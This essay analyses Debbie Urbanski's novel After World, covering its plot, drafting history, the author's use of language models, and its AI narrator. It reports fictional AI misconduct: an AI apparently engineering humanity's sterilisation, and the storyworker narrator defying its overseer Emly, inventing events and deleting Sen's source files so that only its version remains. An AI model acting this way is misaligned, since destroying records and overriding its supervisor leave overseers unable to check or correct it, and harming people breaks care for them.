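# Debbie Urbanski's novel After World and its AI narrator

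## What is After World about, and how was it written?

*After World* is the first novel by Debbie Urbanski, a writer of short stories and essays who lives in Syracuse, New York. Simon & Schuster published it on 5 December 2023. The book is set in a near future in which humanity has died out so that other species can recover from the damage people did. Its narrator is an artificial intelligence whose one job is to write the life of the last human, a teenager named Sen Anon. In The Fantasy Hive's *Author Spotlight* (2024), Urbanski calls the book an epistolary novel, meaning one made up of documents.

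### The story in the order it happens

In *After World*, Sen grows up in a city where armed guards stand beside the zoo enclosures and murals in the cages show habitats that no longer exist. The law forbids having children. Her mothers are scientists who got an exemption because their work was part of the effort to save humanity, the novelist Cory Doctorow explains in Pluralistic's *Debbie Urbanski's 'After World'* (2023). Some people leave the planet on "exit ships", which do not seem to go anywhere, Andy Sawyer notes in his review for Strange Horizons.

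People ask an AI named JENNI to solve the climate problem, and JENNI proposes removing humans from the ecosystem. Coates (2024), in a review titled *After World*, reports that people ostensibly reject the idea and assume nobody would ever carry it out. Then a virus spreads that sterilises everyone alive. The Massachusetts Review's *After World* treats the virus as JENNI's plan carried out, while Sawyer thinks humanity either volunteered or "very possibly has been volunteered" by the machine. None of the three reviews identifies anyone who gave the order.

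The novel calls the virus S. and counts time from its release, so S.–5861 means 5,861 days before the release and S.+197 means 197 days after. The years that follow are the Great Transition. Urbanski defined the term for the podcaster Jane McConnell as the period from when people know they are going extinct to when the natural world has recovered and humans are gone.

During the Transition, an AI-run programme called the Digital Human Archive Project (DHAP) records everyone still alive through cameras, microphones and body sensors. AIs turn each life into a story and upload it to Maia, a simulated world also called Afterworld, where the person will supposedly live on. Urbanski described these AIs to McConnell as a hierarchy, with narrower jobs at the lower levels. A large AI, mostly unnamed in the book, is at the top. Emly, one rank lower, runs the archive project. The storyworkers under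 Emly think less independently, and each writes one human life. In the launch statement Sawyer quotes, Emly promises a storyworker for every person who has not opted out.

Sen is 18 when she starts work as a witness. Witnesses are people, most of them young, whom the Department of Transition keeps alive for a time to watch nature come back and write down what they see. They write by hand in notebooks, which drones take away when full. Drones also bring food, and Doctorow says the amount depends on how good the notes are. According to their instructions, nobody may ever read what the witnesses write, and the purpose of writing is to make sure they pay attention.

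In Chapter 2.0 of the novel, Urbanski gives the official reasons for keeping Sen alive. Sen's notes will improve the archive by documenting the change from a human point of view, and they will prove that people took part willingly. They should also help move human thinking from anthropocentric, which values the world by what it means for humans, to Earth-centric, which counts humans as one species among millions. The department has calculated that in 1,396 more days, the resources Sen uses and the harm she does by accident will outweigh the benefit of her notes.

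She is bad at the job. She does not know the names of the plants and birds around her, and she burned the witnessing manual after thumbing through it once. The manual bans vulgarity, repetition, abstraction, anthropomorphism, Latin, negativity and mirrors, "literal or metaphorical". Her entry for the day is mostly one swear word. Later that afternoon she fills line after line with her own name.

According to Urbanski, Sen has three mothers. In The Rumpus' *All of Humanity Probably Won't Enjoy My Book* (2024), she names them as Lindsy, Dana and Iris, and says of their domestic arrangement that they "figured something out but didn't bother telling me or the reader". Kirkus Reviews' *After World* also counts three, but The Massachusetts Review and Mercik's *After World by Debbie Urbanski* count two, an easy mistake because the novel gives most of its attention to Lindsy and Dana. Lindsy used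 to make Sen kneel in apology at every cage in the zoo, and once asked her whether she or a plague of snails could destroy more. Sen burns Dana's farewell letter on S.+197, two days after being left alone in a dead man's cabin south of Syracuse. All three mothers end their own lives. Kirkus Reviews leaves open whether they do it from despair or as a sacrifice, and Doctorow adds a practical motive, that Sen's food will last longer without them.

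Sen then has nobody. On S.+205 she logs on to a chat service for witnesses, but no interview partners are online, and the expected wait soon rises from 302 minutes to 427. She gives up and talks to herself about the extinct animals she pretended to dream of as a child because her mother thought such dreams were a hopeful sign. Elephants wander the woods nearby because a guard opened the zoo cages after the news about S. According to the publisher's summary, the archive already holds 12,000,203,891 people, and only Sen is missing.

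Sen dies alone in the cabin. Her storyworker, [storyworker] ad39-393a-7fbc, which identifies her as Human 2272696176, compiles her life and becomes attached to her. Urbanski writes in a summary for ASLE, an association for the study of literature and the environment, that the narrator looks for a way to save Sen "even though Sen is already dead".

### How the book rearranges it

Urbanski tells almost none of this in order. Sen lies dead on the cabin floor in the first scene, and the Publishers Weekly review, *After World* (2023), describes the rest as an electronic dossier that slowly reveals how she died. According to Mercik, the story moves at once back through the events that brought Sen to the cabin and forward to her last days.

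The dossier holds Sen's notebooks, chat transcripts, computer logs, charts, a recipe for a layered vegetable torte and four pages of deleted internet directories. It also includes a set of reports compiled by Wynn Zable, who used to write novels about the apocalypse, and a linguist's glossary for the end of the Anthropocene, the age of human influence on the planet. The glossary begins as a list of new words and old words due for removal, and ends as the diary of its compiler, who is starving and whose boss has stopped replying. An invented history textbook includes discussion questions, such as whether saving the world should be a choice or whether it is acceptable to force people to do it. Urbanski told McConnell she hoped readers would stop and try to answer.

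Chapter 2.0 combines these pieces. It opens with ordinary third-person narration in the present tense, breaks off for a line of machine log, switches to Sen's chat transcript, and ends with the narrator explaining, with a citation, that long chapters lose readers. The log line is stamped S.+3917. If that number counts days, as the others do, the storyworker is writing nearly eleven years after the virus and more than six years after Sen's term as a witness should have ended. Sawyer observes that the novel takes place both over several decades and in "something under six minutes", which is presumably how long the machine needs to do its work.

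Urbanski meant the book to be demanding. She told The Rumpus that she loves novels such as *Dracula* and *House of Leaves*, where the reader must assemble a story from letters, clippings and diaries. She also said that anyone reading about the last human on Earth "should expect to have to do some work".

### Eight years of drafts

In Book Notions' *Q&A With Debbie Urbanski*, Urbanski says the novel took about eight years. That fits what she told McConnell, that it began when she read Elizabeth Kolbert's *The Sixth Extinction* in 2016. She was upset by Kolbert's account of a frog that once covered whole forests and that scientists could hardly find a few decades later. In another of the extinction books she read in those years, a scientist mentioned calmly that humans will go extinct like every other species. She told John Knych, in *Debbie Urbanski*, that she had not thought about this before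 and that the calm interested her as much as the fact. She also felt guilty about how much she enjoyed post-apocalyptic fiction, which is mostly about heroic survivors, and she did not expect to be one.

The novel's form came from a short story, "An Incomplete Timeline of What We Tried". Vice's *Debbie Urbanski*, a page listing her work for its science-fiction outlet Terraform, dates the story to 15 December 2017. TRANSCEND Media Service's *An Incomplete Timeline of What We Tried* (2017) has the full text. The story is a list of things people did about the climate, in reverse order, with no characters or scenes. The first entry is "Human extinction." The second is the coordinated release of a sterilisation virus, and the third is the no-child laws. Entries further down include daily calorie limits, mirrors in space to reflect sunlight, a treaty, bumper stickers and home-made yogurt. The last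 entry is an instruction to turn off the lights when leaving a room.

The reverse order changes how each item reads. The last polar bear dies on a live news feed well before the reader reaches "Another campaign to save the polar bears." Coca-Cola takes polar bears off its cans because they depress customers, and the company puts them on the cans many entries later. When the reader gets to the small household measures, they already know how those efforts turn out. *After World* likewise opens with Sen's body, so the reader knows from the start how her story ends.

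Urbanski told McConnell that the timeline was "like the center of the novel". A version of it also appears in the book, and Doctorow reads the whole plot as an expansion of its second entry. The earlier story has no AI; JENNI and the storyworkers came later. Nobody in the story asks a machine for advice, and there is no hint of who coordinates the virus's "coordinated release".

Some smaller pieces of the novel also originated in Terraform. Signs of a past war with aliens puzzled Sawyer. Urbanski told Knych that these refer to one of her earlier stories, in which only women fight a war and they come home changed. Vice's list includes a 2016 story written as the sixth-to-last human chat ever recorded, which looks like a forerunner of Sen's unanswered log-ons.

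The first full draft had no narrator and consisted of primary sources out of order, as if someone, possibly not a human, had found them in a box. Urbanski told The Rumpus that she pictured the reader digging the box out of the ground, preferably at night, and trying to make sense of the damaged and partly illegible documents.

Urbanski's first agent thought the novel was too fragmented to sell, especially as a debut, and wanted a single narrator to hold it together. In Literature & Latte's *Write Now with Scrivener, Episode no. 37*, Urbanski recalls that in 2019 the two of them tried to work out who could narrate a book in which everyone was dead, and settled on an AI because the idea was "floating around". The narrator that makes the novel look topical therefore began as a fix for a structural problem, three years before ChatGPT was released.

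The AI narrator almost didn't make it into the published novel. Urbanski's first agent left the profession, and a second sold the book to an editor who then left his publisher. Under the replacement editor, Urbanski wrote a version without the AI. She restored the narrator when she revised the novel again for Simon & Schuster, where Tim O'Connell edited it. She wrote the first chapter about fifteen times, each in a different voice. For a while she planned to have the narrator learn to write over the course of the book, and in one section it attempted a scene in hieroglyphics, Braille and Pig Latin. Her editor told her that bad writing is dull to read even when it is deliberate, and they decided that the narrator should change emotionally instead. O'Connell also asked for shorter chapters and liked the charts. At some earlier stage, an agent had asked her to add some hope by ending with a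 few humans floating in space. Urbanski refused because she thought the survivors would only repeat the same mistakes elsewhere.

The publisher had planned to release the book in early 2024. In 2023, amid wildfires and talk in the *New York Times* of AI causing human extinction, it moved the date up to 5 December. Urbanski told McConnell that she and her editors found the coincidence unnerving.

### What the language models wrote

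When Urbanski began writing in the narrator's voice in 2019, she had never used a large language model (LLM), an AI that learns from huge amounts of text to produce text of its own. LLMs came into the work in about 2021, when she got access to one during the final revisions. People had to apply for access, which was offered partly to writers and artists willing to experiment.

The most routine use of AI was for citations. The narrator supports its claims with references to scholarship, much of it from the future. Urbanski got tired of inventing titles, so she had GPT-3, GPT-4 and ChatGPT make up some of them, partly because she was curious what titles and journals they would choose. She has not said which ones they wrote. The book mixes these citations with real institutions, and McConnell, who looked several up, could not always tell which were real. Urbanski also looked for a text that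 might inspire the storyworker to take control of the story, and she thinks a line about gaining control by shaping one's own narrative came from ChatGPT or Bing.

Other requests produced nothing useful. In *Why Novelists Should Embrace Artificial Intelligence*, a 2023 essay for Literary Hub, Urbanski lists some of the titles GPT-3 suggested for the novel, including *Eve: A Love Story*. When she pointed out that the book has no Eve, the model replied that the title was a cute play on words. She also gave GPT-4 a few lines about the world after humans and asked it to finish the paragraph. It described woods that inhale, with a creek for veins and moss for skin. She called the result "overwrought and unpleasant". It is also full of the anthropomorphism that Sen's witnessing manual forbids.

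The conversations helped Urbanski more than the prose did. She asked the models what an AI would dream about if it dreamed, and what it might want to know about being human. She told Knych that she knew she was talking to a language model, but that the exchanges worked as a kind of role-play and helped her imagine an entity trying to sound human. Early models were more useful for this than later ones because they were worse at sounding human, and talking to them felt like talking to an alien.

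The novel does include one longer piece of machine text, a prayer that GPT-4 produced after days of bad poems and songs. The prayer, addressed to a series of abstractions including "the embodiment of growth and expansion", is for the strength to "manifest my desires". Urbanski put it at a turning point of the novel. It must have been one of the last additions, because GPT-4 only became public in March 2023. By her own accounts, LLMs supplied a small share of the book's words. Her publisher also used an AI to draft the reading-group questions. Readers learn this in the last question, where they are asked how they feel about it.

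In her Literary Hub essay, Urbanski is cheerful about working with language models and writes, "I feel lucky to get to be here." She grants that copyright and pay for the writers whose books went into the training data are important, but she thinks these issues dominate the discussion, and she also wants to talk about what people and machines might write together. She describes her sessions with the models as more than typing in prompts, because they are a collaboration that builds on earlier exchanges.

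Urbanski was less sure by March 2025, when she spoke to Matthew Thomas Meade in *An Interview with Debbie Urbanski*, soon after *The Guardian* had printed a short story by an OpenAI model. She said the story made her want to cry a little, "and not necessarily in a good or bad way". She felt as if people had built the bomb and were now going to set it off, though part of her wanted to see where the experiment led. She found the story's style imitative. She wondered whether stories written by humans would come to seem quaint, something to pay for on special occasions, like fancy wedding invitations. When Meade asked whether writing the prompt makes someone the author, she guessed that people would like to say yes, but thought that this "somehow seems wrong".

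The conversation with Knych is undated, but he mentions the imminent fourth volume of Adrian Tchaikovsky's *Children of Time* series, which puts it in early 2026. By then, Urbanski said, writers were "strongly discouraged, almost forbidden" from using LLM text, because of the lawsuits and what had come out about training data. She told Knych she was not sure she would still include the machine-written prayer if the novel were coming out today. Her doubt was about what the literary world would accept, and she did not say she regretted the prayer. She explained that the trouble over training data "really hadn't come to light yet" when she was experimenting. That may be true of 2021, but not of the months when the prayer was added, since her own 2023 essay describes writers' anger that AI companies had trained on their copyrighted books without paying them.

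## How does the AI narrator tell Sen's story, and does it come to care for her?

### The file, the novels and the rules

The storyworker starts with a file on Sen that, according to Simon & Schuster's description of the novel, holds 3.72 terabytes of images, log files, security reports, location tracking, purchase histories, biometrics and camera feeds. That would fit on one ordinary hard drive, which is not much for a life filmed from several angles, so some other system has presumably cut down the footage first. Before turning the file into a book, the storyworker read 64,213 novels "to learn the craft of human documentation" (quoted by Sawyer in Strange Horizons).

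The publisher's description also lists the potential fatal errors of the assignment: hardware failure, inconsistent data, inability to follow the archive's procedures, empathy, insubordination and hallucinations. (An AI hallucinates when it confidently states something its data doesn't support.) Caring about Sen therefore counts as a malfunction, just as hardware failure does. These rules make the job close to impossible, because the storyworker has to write a novel. To write a good one, it would have to imagine what other people feel and fill in what nobody recorded, and so commit at least two of the fatal errors, empathy and hallucination.

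Emly enforces further rules while the storyworker writes. The setting NATURAL_WORLD_DESCRIPT controls how much nature goes into the text, and NARRATOR_INVOLVEMENT, which appears in a line a reader quotes on the novel's Goodreads page, controls how far the narrator may intrude. When either goes out of range, a warning interrupts the story.

Within these limits the storyworker counts things. Sawyer complains, fairly mildly, that it notes every little fact where a skilful human author would pick a few. When Dana searches the cabin drawers, the narrator reports 17 empty soy chip wrappers and a 12-inch piece of ribbon. It gives the same weight to paper scraps on which the previous occupant had listed what frightened them. Elsewhere it records that Lindsy has smoothed Sen's hair 9,598 times in 18 years, or about three times every two days, which a camera could count. It then asserts a direct correlation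 between that number and how much a child will miss the mother, and refers the reader to a graph, although nothing in the file measures how much a child misses her.

Urbanski told Knych that she thought the narrator would make sense of things through the graphs. Knych mentions another graph that plots reaching for Sen's hands against closeness, though affection is an odd subject for a neutral archivist.

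### The burning letter

The clearest published example of the method is the scene in Chapter 2.0 where Sen burns Dana's farewell letter. The narrator stops right after the burning to explain how it knows what happened. It cites one camera and two microphones, each identified by a long code, along with the biometrics from Sen's screen. Together they place the moment at 18:43:21 on S.+197, with the letter in Sen's left hand.

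But in the same sentence she clutches the letter "like she might not let it go", which is an interpretation. Then Sen tells herself that she will never need to recall her mother again. The narrator gives no source for this thought, though it has just given several for the fire. Sen might have said it aloud near a microphone or written it down later.

That excuse doesn't work for an earlier passage in the chapter, where the narrator lists what Sen leaves out of her notebook that day: her elevated pulse, crying herself to sleep two nights running, and how her chest hurts when she thinks of her mothers. Biometrics would show the pulse and a microphone could pick up the crying. But no sensor could connect the chest pain to thoughts of her mothers, and the narrator has said that Sen didn't write it down.

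The narrator seems not to notice the difference. It calls Sen "lonely and pulsing", then "petrified and bipedal", as if loneliness were as easy to observe as a heartbeat. It says that Sen "likely" does not remember the rules in the witnessing manual, but it states her loneliness without hedging. It also says where she would be that morning if the virus had never existed, which is in the middle row of a biology classroom, listening to a lecture on heredity, though no data could tell it which row. This small invention gives Sen a life in which none of this happened, and the narrator will later do the same thing on a much larger scale.

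After the fire, the narrator marks the passage of time in a few bare phrases, ending with "The days end. The nights come." A log line then interrupts the narration, showing that NATURAL_WORLD_DESCRIPT is out of range and containing the instruction to "interrupt human life with nature". The narrator starts the sentence again in almost the same words, adding goldfinches roosting in the hemlocks and wolves hunting by moonlight, then returns directly to Sen, who is logging on to the chat service.

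So the narrator barely obeys. The goldfinches and wolves it adds have no time, place or camera attached, and could belong to any forest on any night. Earlier in the chapter, it described a particular cedar waxwing swallowing a particular buckthorn berry. Urbanski told The Fantasy Hive that she wanted to describe nature as an AI might see it, with wonder at every detail. The waxwing fits that aim much better than the goldfinches and wolves.

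The log line is dated S.+3917, which is 3,720 days after the fire. The file on Sen is also 3,720 gigabytes, which may be a coincidence. The storyworker narrates in the present tense and counts Sen's remaining days of work as though they were still to come, so a reader can easily forget that the recordings it is watching are ten years old. It can change only the account of Sen's life, whatever it comes to want for her.

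### Writing by the manual

The narrator learned to write from books about writing, and it cites them in its story. At the pond it gives three names for a single bulrush, one of them in Latin. It then remembers that brevity is a quality of confident writing, citing Kumar, from sixteen years before the virus. It tells the reader to assume from now on that Sen does not know the name of any plant or animal it mentions. Urbanski told McConnell in *Debbie Urbanski transcript* that the citations are most frequent near the beginning because the narrator is still learning and less sure of itself.

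Some of what the narrator has learned is slightly wrong. It reports that Lindsy "had once told Sen in a flashback" that an earlier, more selfish humanity liked the taste of blood. A flashback is a way of arranging a story, and nobody can speak in one. The mistake is funny, but it makes some sense for this narrator, which knows Sen's childhood only as stored footage that it can open in any order. It also treats fiction as evidence about the world, remarking that if Sen had read more horror, she would have known that burning a letter does not stop a person from being haunted.

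The narrator ends the chapter by defending short chapters, citing V. Kapustiak's *Reader Retention Rates and DNF Shelves* ("DNF" is readers' shorthand for "did not finish"). The work dates from S.–7138 and is about thirty years old when the narrator consults it, by which time no humans are left alive. Kapustiak makes an exception for fantasy, but the narrator decides that Sen's life is not a fantasy, "though often she wished it were". It then adds that data can also be broken into packets to make transmission more reliable, and that "The same can be done with a human life." The narrator does not seem to think that moving from chapters to a person changes the subject. Urbanski's editor had given her the same advice about short chapters.

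The reading causes a more serious problem when it shapes what the storyworker reports. The Massachusetts Review quotes the storyworker's view that the most believable role for mothers in fiction, particularly post-apocalyptic fiction, is "that of the self-sacrificer". This makes its account of why Sen's mothers died unreliable, because any sacrifice it reports may come from the 64,213 novels and not from the file. Mercik wonders throughout the book whether a given event happened or whether the storyworker took it from another novel.

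### From third person to "I"

In Chapter 2.0, the narrator never calls itself "I" and uses impersonal phrases such as "it can be determined". Urbanski chose in revision to focus on the narrator's emotional change rather than on a plot about learning to write, and that change starts from this distance. A reader on the book-review site Hardcover found the opening section cold and hard to get through, but thought the coldness was worthwhile because the voice softens so gradually afterwards. For Mercik, the turn comes when the storyworker becomes an "I" and starts trying out ways to write itself into Sen's story.

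A passage quoted on Goodreads shows how it does this. Sen and Dana have found the dead man whose cabin they will live in, and Dana has to bury him "while Sen watches and I watch", which puts the narrator at the graveside too. The narrator complains that Dana acts as if it can't help, when narrators in novels help all the time, "with both tangible and intangible tasks". It is still following the manuals in a sense, because it has found a precedent in them for doing what it wants.

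Emly objects, warning in another quoted line that NARRATOR_INVOLVEMENT is out of range "again" and ordering an immediate return to the third person. At some point the storyworker tells Emly to drop the formalities, since they don't have to talk like that any more. Sawyer reports that their messages eventually become arguments.

The storyworker and Emly seem to disagree about more than style. McConnell read out a speech by one of the book's AIs that begins "Don't lecture to me about the dangers of prioritizing human pain" and goes on to blame the world's troubles on people who would avoid human discomfort at any cost and could not recognise pain unlike their own. McConnell did not specify which AI is speaking, and the lines alone do not settle it, but it sounds like the storyworker repeating Emly's own lecture back to it. The speech certainly rejects the archive's Earth-centric position. Kirkus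 Reviews observes that the storyworker loses its non-human perspective as it gets deeper into Sen's life.

Urbanski also encouraged the storyworker with a machine-written line about gaining control by shaping one's own narrative. This is ordinary advice for a person about their own life, but the storyworker is assigned to write about Sen's life, and she never agreed to let it take control of that.

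Sen is dead, so the storyworker can save her only by changing the record. The Hardcover reader describes it going over Sen's past and simulating different outcomes. According to one Goodreads reader, the storyworker sometimes replaces what happened with what it wishes had happened, because that is as close as it can come to protecting her. Another Goodreads reader quotes a sentence from page 317 in which it erases Sen's source documents from the archive's servers, "as they are no longer necessary to her or to me". The names of the deleted files fill the next two pages.

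This is much worse than making up a seat in a classroom, because once the files are gone, nobody can compare the story with the footage, and the storyworker's version is the only one left. Vice's *What a Novel About an AI Documenting the Last Human Says About...* calls the narrator unreliable, and some readers finished the book unable to tell which parts of Sen's story were real. One of them found Emly's interruptions useful because they pulled the account back towards what had happened. This is slightly awkward for anyone rooting for the storyworker, since Emly runs a programme that treats people as files but is also the only character trying to keep the file accurate.

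### Is it love?

The publisher describes an AI that will "fall in love with the novel's subject", and Publishers Weekly refers to an "eventual romance". The interviewer for The Rumpus suspected that promotional material had encouraged this reading and called the relationship "both more subtle and more complicated". Urbanski's own descriptions vary. She told Literature & Latte that the narrator uses storytelling to "fall in love or care deeply", and on Goodreads she lists "post-body love" among the book's elements. She told Knych that "someone is in love in the end", but that whether this is what Sen wanted is debatable.

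When Knych asked why the narrator comes to care for Sen, Urbanski suggested two reasons and said hers was not the only possible answer. First, novels are full of love, romantic and otherwise, so a machine that learns about people from novels will learn that love is a large part of any human story. Second, studying something closely can lead to caring about it. During the pandemic, Urbanski took magnified photographs of insects and plants with her phone, began to learn their names, and came to care about dandelions and ants she would once have pulled up or ignored. The narrator studies Sen in the same way, and getting to know her becomes "a pathway to love".

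If the training is responsible, the storyworker may be falling in love for the same reason it keeps its chapters short, to imitate successful novels. Close study is a better reason to love Sen, because it depends on her. Someone who loves ants after looking at them for a month has learned something about them. But neither cause explains why this storyworker in particular rebels, since each of some twelve billion lives had its own storyworker, and presumably all of them had novels to learn from and a file to study. The list of fatal errors suggests that whoever designed the archive expected some storyworkers to do the same.

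The strongest statement of feeling comes on page 245, in a passage that Knych read aloud. The speaker says that if it had a body, it would take the listener's past, present and future suffering and "store your suffering in the cavity of my chest", close to its heart, if it had one. The published transcript credits these lines to "Son", its usual misspelling of Sen. That is almost certainly a mistake, and the speaker is very probably the storyworker. Sen has a body, and its slow failure takes up much of the book. An uploaded Sen would not have one, but she would remember having had a heart. Knych also used the passage to ask why the AI falls in love, and Urbanski answered by talking about the narrator without questioning the quotation.

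On that reading, the word "store" matters. The storyworker's job is already to store Sen's suffering, and the file contains terabytes of it. But the storyworker wants to hold the suffering so that Sen doesn't have to, which a copy cannot do. It can take away past suffering only by writing that it never happened.

Sen can't respond to any of this because, as Mercik notes, she has no idea a storyworker exists. Coates quotes a description of it as "an imperceptible wariness" outside people's field of vision, which leaves Sen nothing to notice. In The Rumpus, Urbanski asked whether "such a one-sided relationship" can be called love, and she didn't think there was a simple answer. Sawyer compares the storyworker to biographers, who often fall for subjects they will never meet. People do call that love, but it would be hard for a biographer to defend improving the subject's life story and then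 burning the papers as devotion.

Urbanski describes Sen as asexual and aromantic, meaning that she is not interested in sexual or romantic relationships. The storyworker never mentions this, a deliberate omission by Urbanski, who likes to imagine a future in which such identities are too ordinary to need mentioning. Whether or not she intended it, a narrator that learned from love stories has also left out the fact about Sen that fits a love story least. If the storyworker's feelings are romantic, it is offering Sen something she did not want from anyone. "Care" is the safer word, because the storyworker plainly wants to spare Sen pain and defies Emly to try. It is much less clear that it has considered what she would choose.

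Urbanski's other question to The Rumpus was "Are we seeing the real Sen?" Chapter 2.0 gives some reason to doubt that we are. The narrator remarks that Sen "doesn't care much about the names of things". A few pages later, in the chat transcript, Sen remembers her mother sitting on her bed early in the morning, asking about her dreams and naming the animals in them: the Tasmanian tiger, the passenger pigeon, the quagga. When Sen stopped dreaming of animals, she crept into the study at night to find more in her mother's books. She thinks her mother liked her best when she dreamed about animals. Eventually she got tired of lying about her dreams and described the real ones, and her mother stopped wanting to hear them. Someone with that history might have her own reasons for not learning what a buckthorn is. The narrator includes both the remark and the transcript but never connects them.

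## Does the novel present humanity's end and upload as a good thing?

### What JENNI was asked

People ask JENNI to stop the environment from collapsing, and JENNI answers that humans should be removed. Whether this is a good answer depends on what people wanted to save. McConnell read out a question from the novel's invented history textbook about whether people who set out to fix the climate should try to save the planet and its "diversity of species" or humanity and its way of life. Removing humans achieves the first goal but destroys everything the second was meant to protect.

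Urbanski told McConnell that she would split the second goal in two, because she wishes people distinguished more clearly between humanity and its way of life. That leaves room for keeping the people and changing how they live, an option missing from JENNI's plan. She gives the example of switching to a greener car, which leaves the long commute in place, and would like people to ask whether they need the commute. When Knych asked her about nuclear power, she wondered whether we need so much energy, and suggested that everyone agree on the goal before choosing the means. In the novel it may be too late for this. In a passage quoted on Goodreads, a character wishes for another way but decides there isn't one, because the gap between what humans demanded and what they needed has grown too wide.

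The argument for the plan is that it sacrifices one species to save a great many. That is a good trade if all species, humans included, are "equally important", as Urbanski's summary for ASLE treats them. But Sen's society does not treat people as equals of other animals. The law forbids Sen to put her own survival above an animal's, even when the animal is dead and rotting in a pond. The novel's glossary lists an Endangered Rights Amendment that lets ordinary citizens maim or "dispose of" anyone who harms an animal or its environment. Urbanski told McConnell that this sounds horrific and that she would like to get away from violence altogether. In Chapter 2.0, the narrator says Lindsy wanted humans "to be less important or not important at all", and only the first of these is compatible with equality.

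Individual animals do not do especially well either. Most of the animals the guard let out of the zoo will die by spring because they depended on their keepers. The narrator comments, "There are times when sacrifices must be made to achieve a larger goal." The comment is odd because this society protects the carcass of a raccoon.

### Who released the virus?

Published accounts of the novel contradict each other on whether humanity chooses its end. Mercik writes that people "choose sacrifice". The interviewer for The Rumpus writes that artificial intelligence decided to eradicate them, and Willis, in *Syracuse-based author explores AI, climate change, apocalypse in debut novel*, refers to "the forced extinction of humanity".

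The novel's opening pages, available online as BingeBooks' *Level Zeros*, best fit Coates's account, in which people ostensibly rejected the idea. One of Sen's mothers, a scientist, tells her that S. is impossible, "a ridiculous rumor". The narrator adds that her mother isn't lying, since humanity expected to be around for much longer. If humanity had agreed to the virus, a scientist who was helping in the effort to save it would surely have heard about the agreement.

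One Goodreads reader reports that S. had been out for 140 days before anyone knew. Another finished the book without learning who engineered S., and suspected the AIs that run Afterworld. Sen's reported ages give that suspicion some support. The publisher's summary says the archive project began when she was seventeen, while Doctorow says she was eighteen when the world learned that everyone was sterile. If both ages are right, somebody was preparing the afterlife before the public knew about the sterility. But the publisher's summary may be mistaken, and Doctorow himself says the news prompted the scanning.

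Urbanski does not settle who is behind the Great Transition. She spoke to McConnell of "whoever and or whatever is organizing the Great Transition", and in her *The Big Idea* essay on the novel she writes only that several "not-evil-and-maybe-even-benevolent AIs are involved". The most likely reading is that AIs released the virus or helped to, perhaps with human accomplices. Nothing suggests that people in general had a say.

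### How willing were people?

Nobody consented to sterilisation. Sterilisation alone would have taken most of a century to end humanity, but Sen, the last human, dies on S.+1706, less than five years after the release. Most of the deaths must come from the hunger, disorder and suicide that follow. The authorities encourage the suicides. Coates notes that regulators stop trying to prevent humanity's end and start trying to ease it. According to Doctorow, people who end their lives early are seen as heroes, but also as a nuisance because somebody has to deal with the bodies. He thinks extinction is "a chaotic act born of desperation" that humanity has convinced itself is noble.

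This makes one official reason for keeping Sen alive look strange. Her notes are supposed to supply "proof that humans participated willingly", but the witnessing manual bans negativity, so a witness can't record being unwilling without breaking the rules and risking getting less food. It is also unclear who needs the proof, since the department tells witnesses that nobody may ever read their work. Sen's one line of swearing, which violates the guidelines, is much better evidence of how she feels about taking part.

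In her farewell letter, Dana tries to recast the sacrifice as voluntary. "Think of your future as a gift," she writes, one that Sen is now giving away, though Sen had not offered it to anyone. Sen burns the letter, and the narrator breaks off the quotation before naming who the gift is for. Another passage that McConnell read out describes the young as having "lost the longest futures", and Urbanski said she wanted the book to acknowledge how badly Sen's generation had been treated.

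The department calculates Sen's time as a useful witness at 1,396 days, which end on S.+1593. Five days later, she writes in her final notebook that she doesn't think there is anyone left in the entire world. She lives for another 108 days and is starving by the end.

The textbook's other question is whether it is acceptable to force people to save the world. Urbanski told McConnell that force "might be the only way to make it happen", because companies and countries have to act as well as individuals, and that people would lose a lot of freedom. She said it was a tough call. One good argument for force is that people who wreck a habitat harm creatures that never agreed to it. A line quoted on Goodreads mocks anyone who would insist on a human right "to destroy this or destroy that". But this argument supports measures like taking away people's cars, which a government can defend by telling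 drivers that their grandchildren will benefit. S. can't be defended that way because it ensures that there will be no grandchildren.

Sen's mothers already believe in the plan, so they are the best test of whether anyone could accept it freely. Doctorow calls them "grimly supportive" of the mass suicides and often unkind to Sen when she is frightened. The Massachusetts Review describes them as hopeless and in pain, facing a future they never wanted for their daughter. Both descriptions seem right. In Terrain.org's *After World: A Novel Excerpt*, Dana and Sen have forty minutes to pack before leaving the city for good. Dana leaves behind her binders of transitional materials and takes a photograph of herself and Lindsy in a field of dandelions. She means to set Sen down somewhere isolated and beautiful. When they reach the cabin and smell the dead man inside, she wants "a shelter around her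 daughter" and wants time to run backward or forward, though she isn't sure which.

Their despair makes "willingly" hard to believe, because even two people who agree that the planet would be better off without humans cannot want the plan for their own child. Their despair doesn't show that the plan is wrong, though, since people grieve over decisions they still think were right.

### A story in place of a body

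In return, people are supposed to get a replacement for their bodies. According to a passage McConnell quoted, being human used to require a physical body, but thanks to DHAP "a story can be substituted for a body". Urbanski said this is the premise of the archive and, she supposes, of the novel, in which the book the storyworker is writing could replace Sen. She hopes she left open whether it does, or whether "we're missing something when we lose our physical bodies".

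Mercik describes the process as uploading consciousnesses, which makes it sound as if a mind moves from a brain to a machine. The launch statement that Sawyer quotes is less encouraging, since it assigns the storyworkers only once humanity's "corporeal presence is gone from the planet", after everyone has died. Sen's file gives her "ending" as S.+1706 and her "digital reconception" as S.+3917, six years later. The AI is writing about Sen after her death, and what it writes will live in Maia under her name.

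The first difficulty is that the records leave things out. Urbanski told The Rumpus that a storyworker could capture the facts of her own life quite well, but would miss the times when she leaves her phone in another room, and what she thinks about while hiking. DHAP's cameras would record her without the phone, but they would still miss her thoughts, as the narrator admits. On the night after Sen and Dana leave the city, Sen panics in the dark under a highway, and Dana calms her by breathing slowly until Sen's breath matches hers. Then Sen falls asleep, and "No known predictive model can determine the pace of her breathing." The narrator says that every model was tried. In the opening scene, it lists the likely expressions on Sen's dead face as fear, disgust, anger, pain or relief, so even with all its data it can't tell whether she died terrified or glad that it was over.

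Sen has already tried a small version of what the archive promises. The game In Reverse re-enacts the past and predicts the future through a hood that connects to the player's brain. Sen has used it to experience her own death 763 times. The game gets the place, the time of day, the angle of the sun and the intensity of her suffering right, but it is wrong about when the flies arrive. Another difference is that "in the game, she comes back to life." Urbanski told McConnell that people in the book find this kind of undoing comforting. Sen eventually tears the wires out of her hood.

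Even perfect records would need someone to turn them into a person, and Sen's storyworker has grown attached to her and started deleting its sources. But even if it had stayed honest, two storyworkers working from the same file could produce two Sens in Maia, each with an equal claim to be the woman who died in the cabin. They could not both be her, and it is hard to see why a single Sen would be her just because no second one was made.

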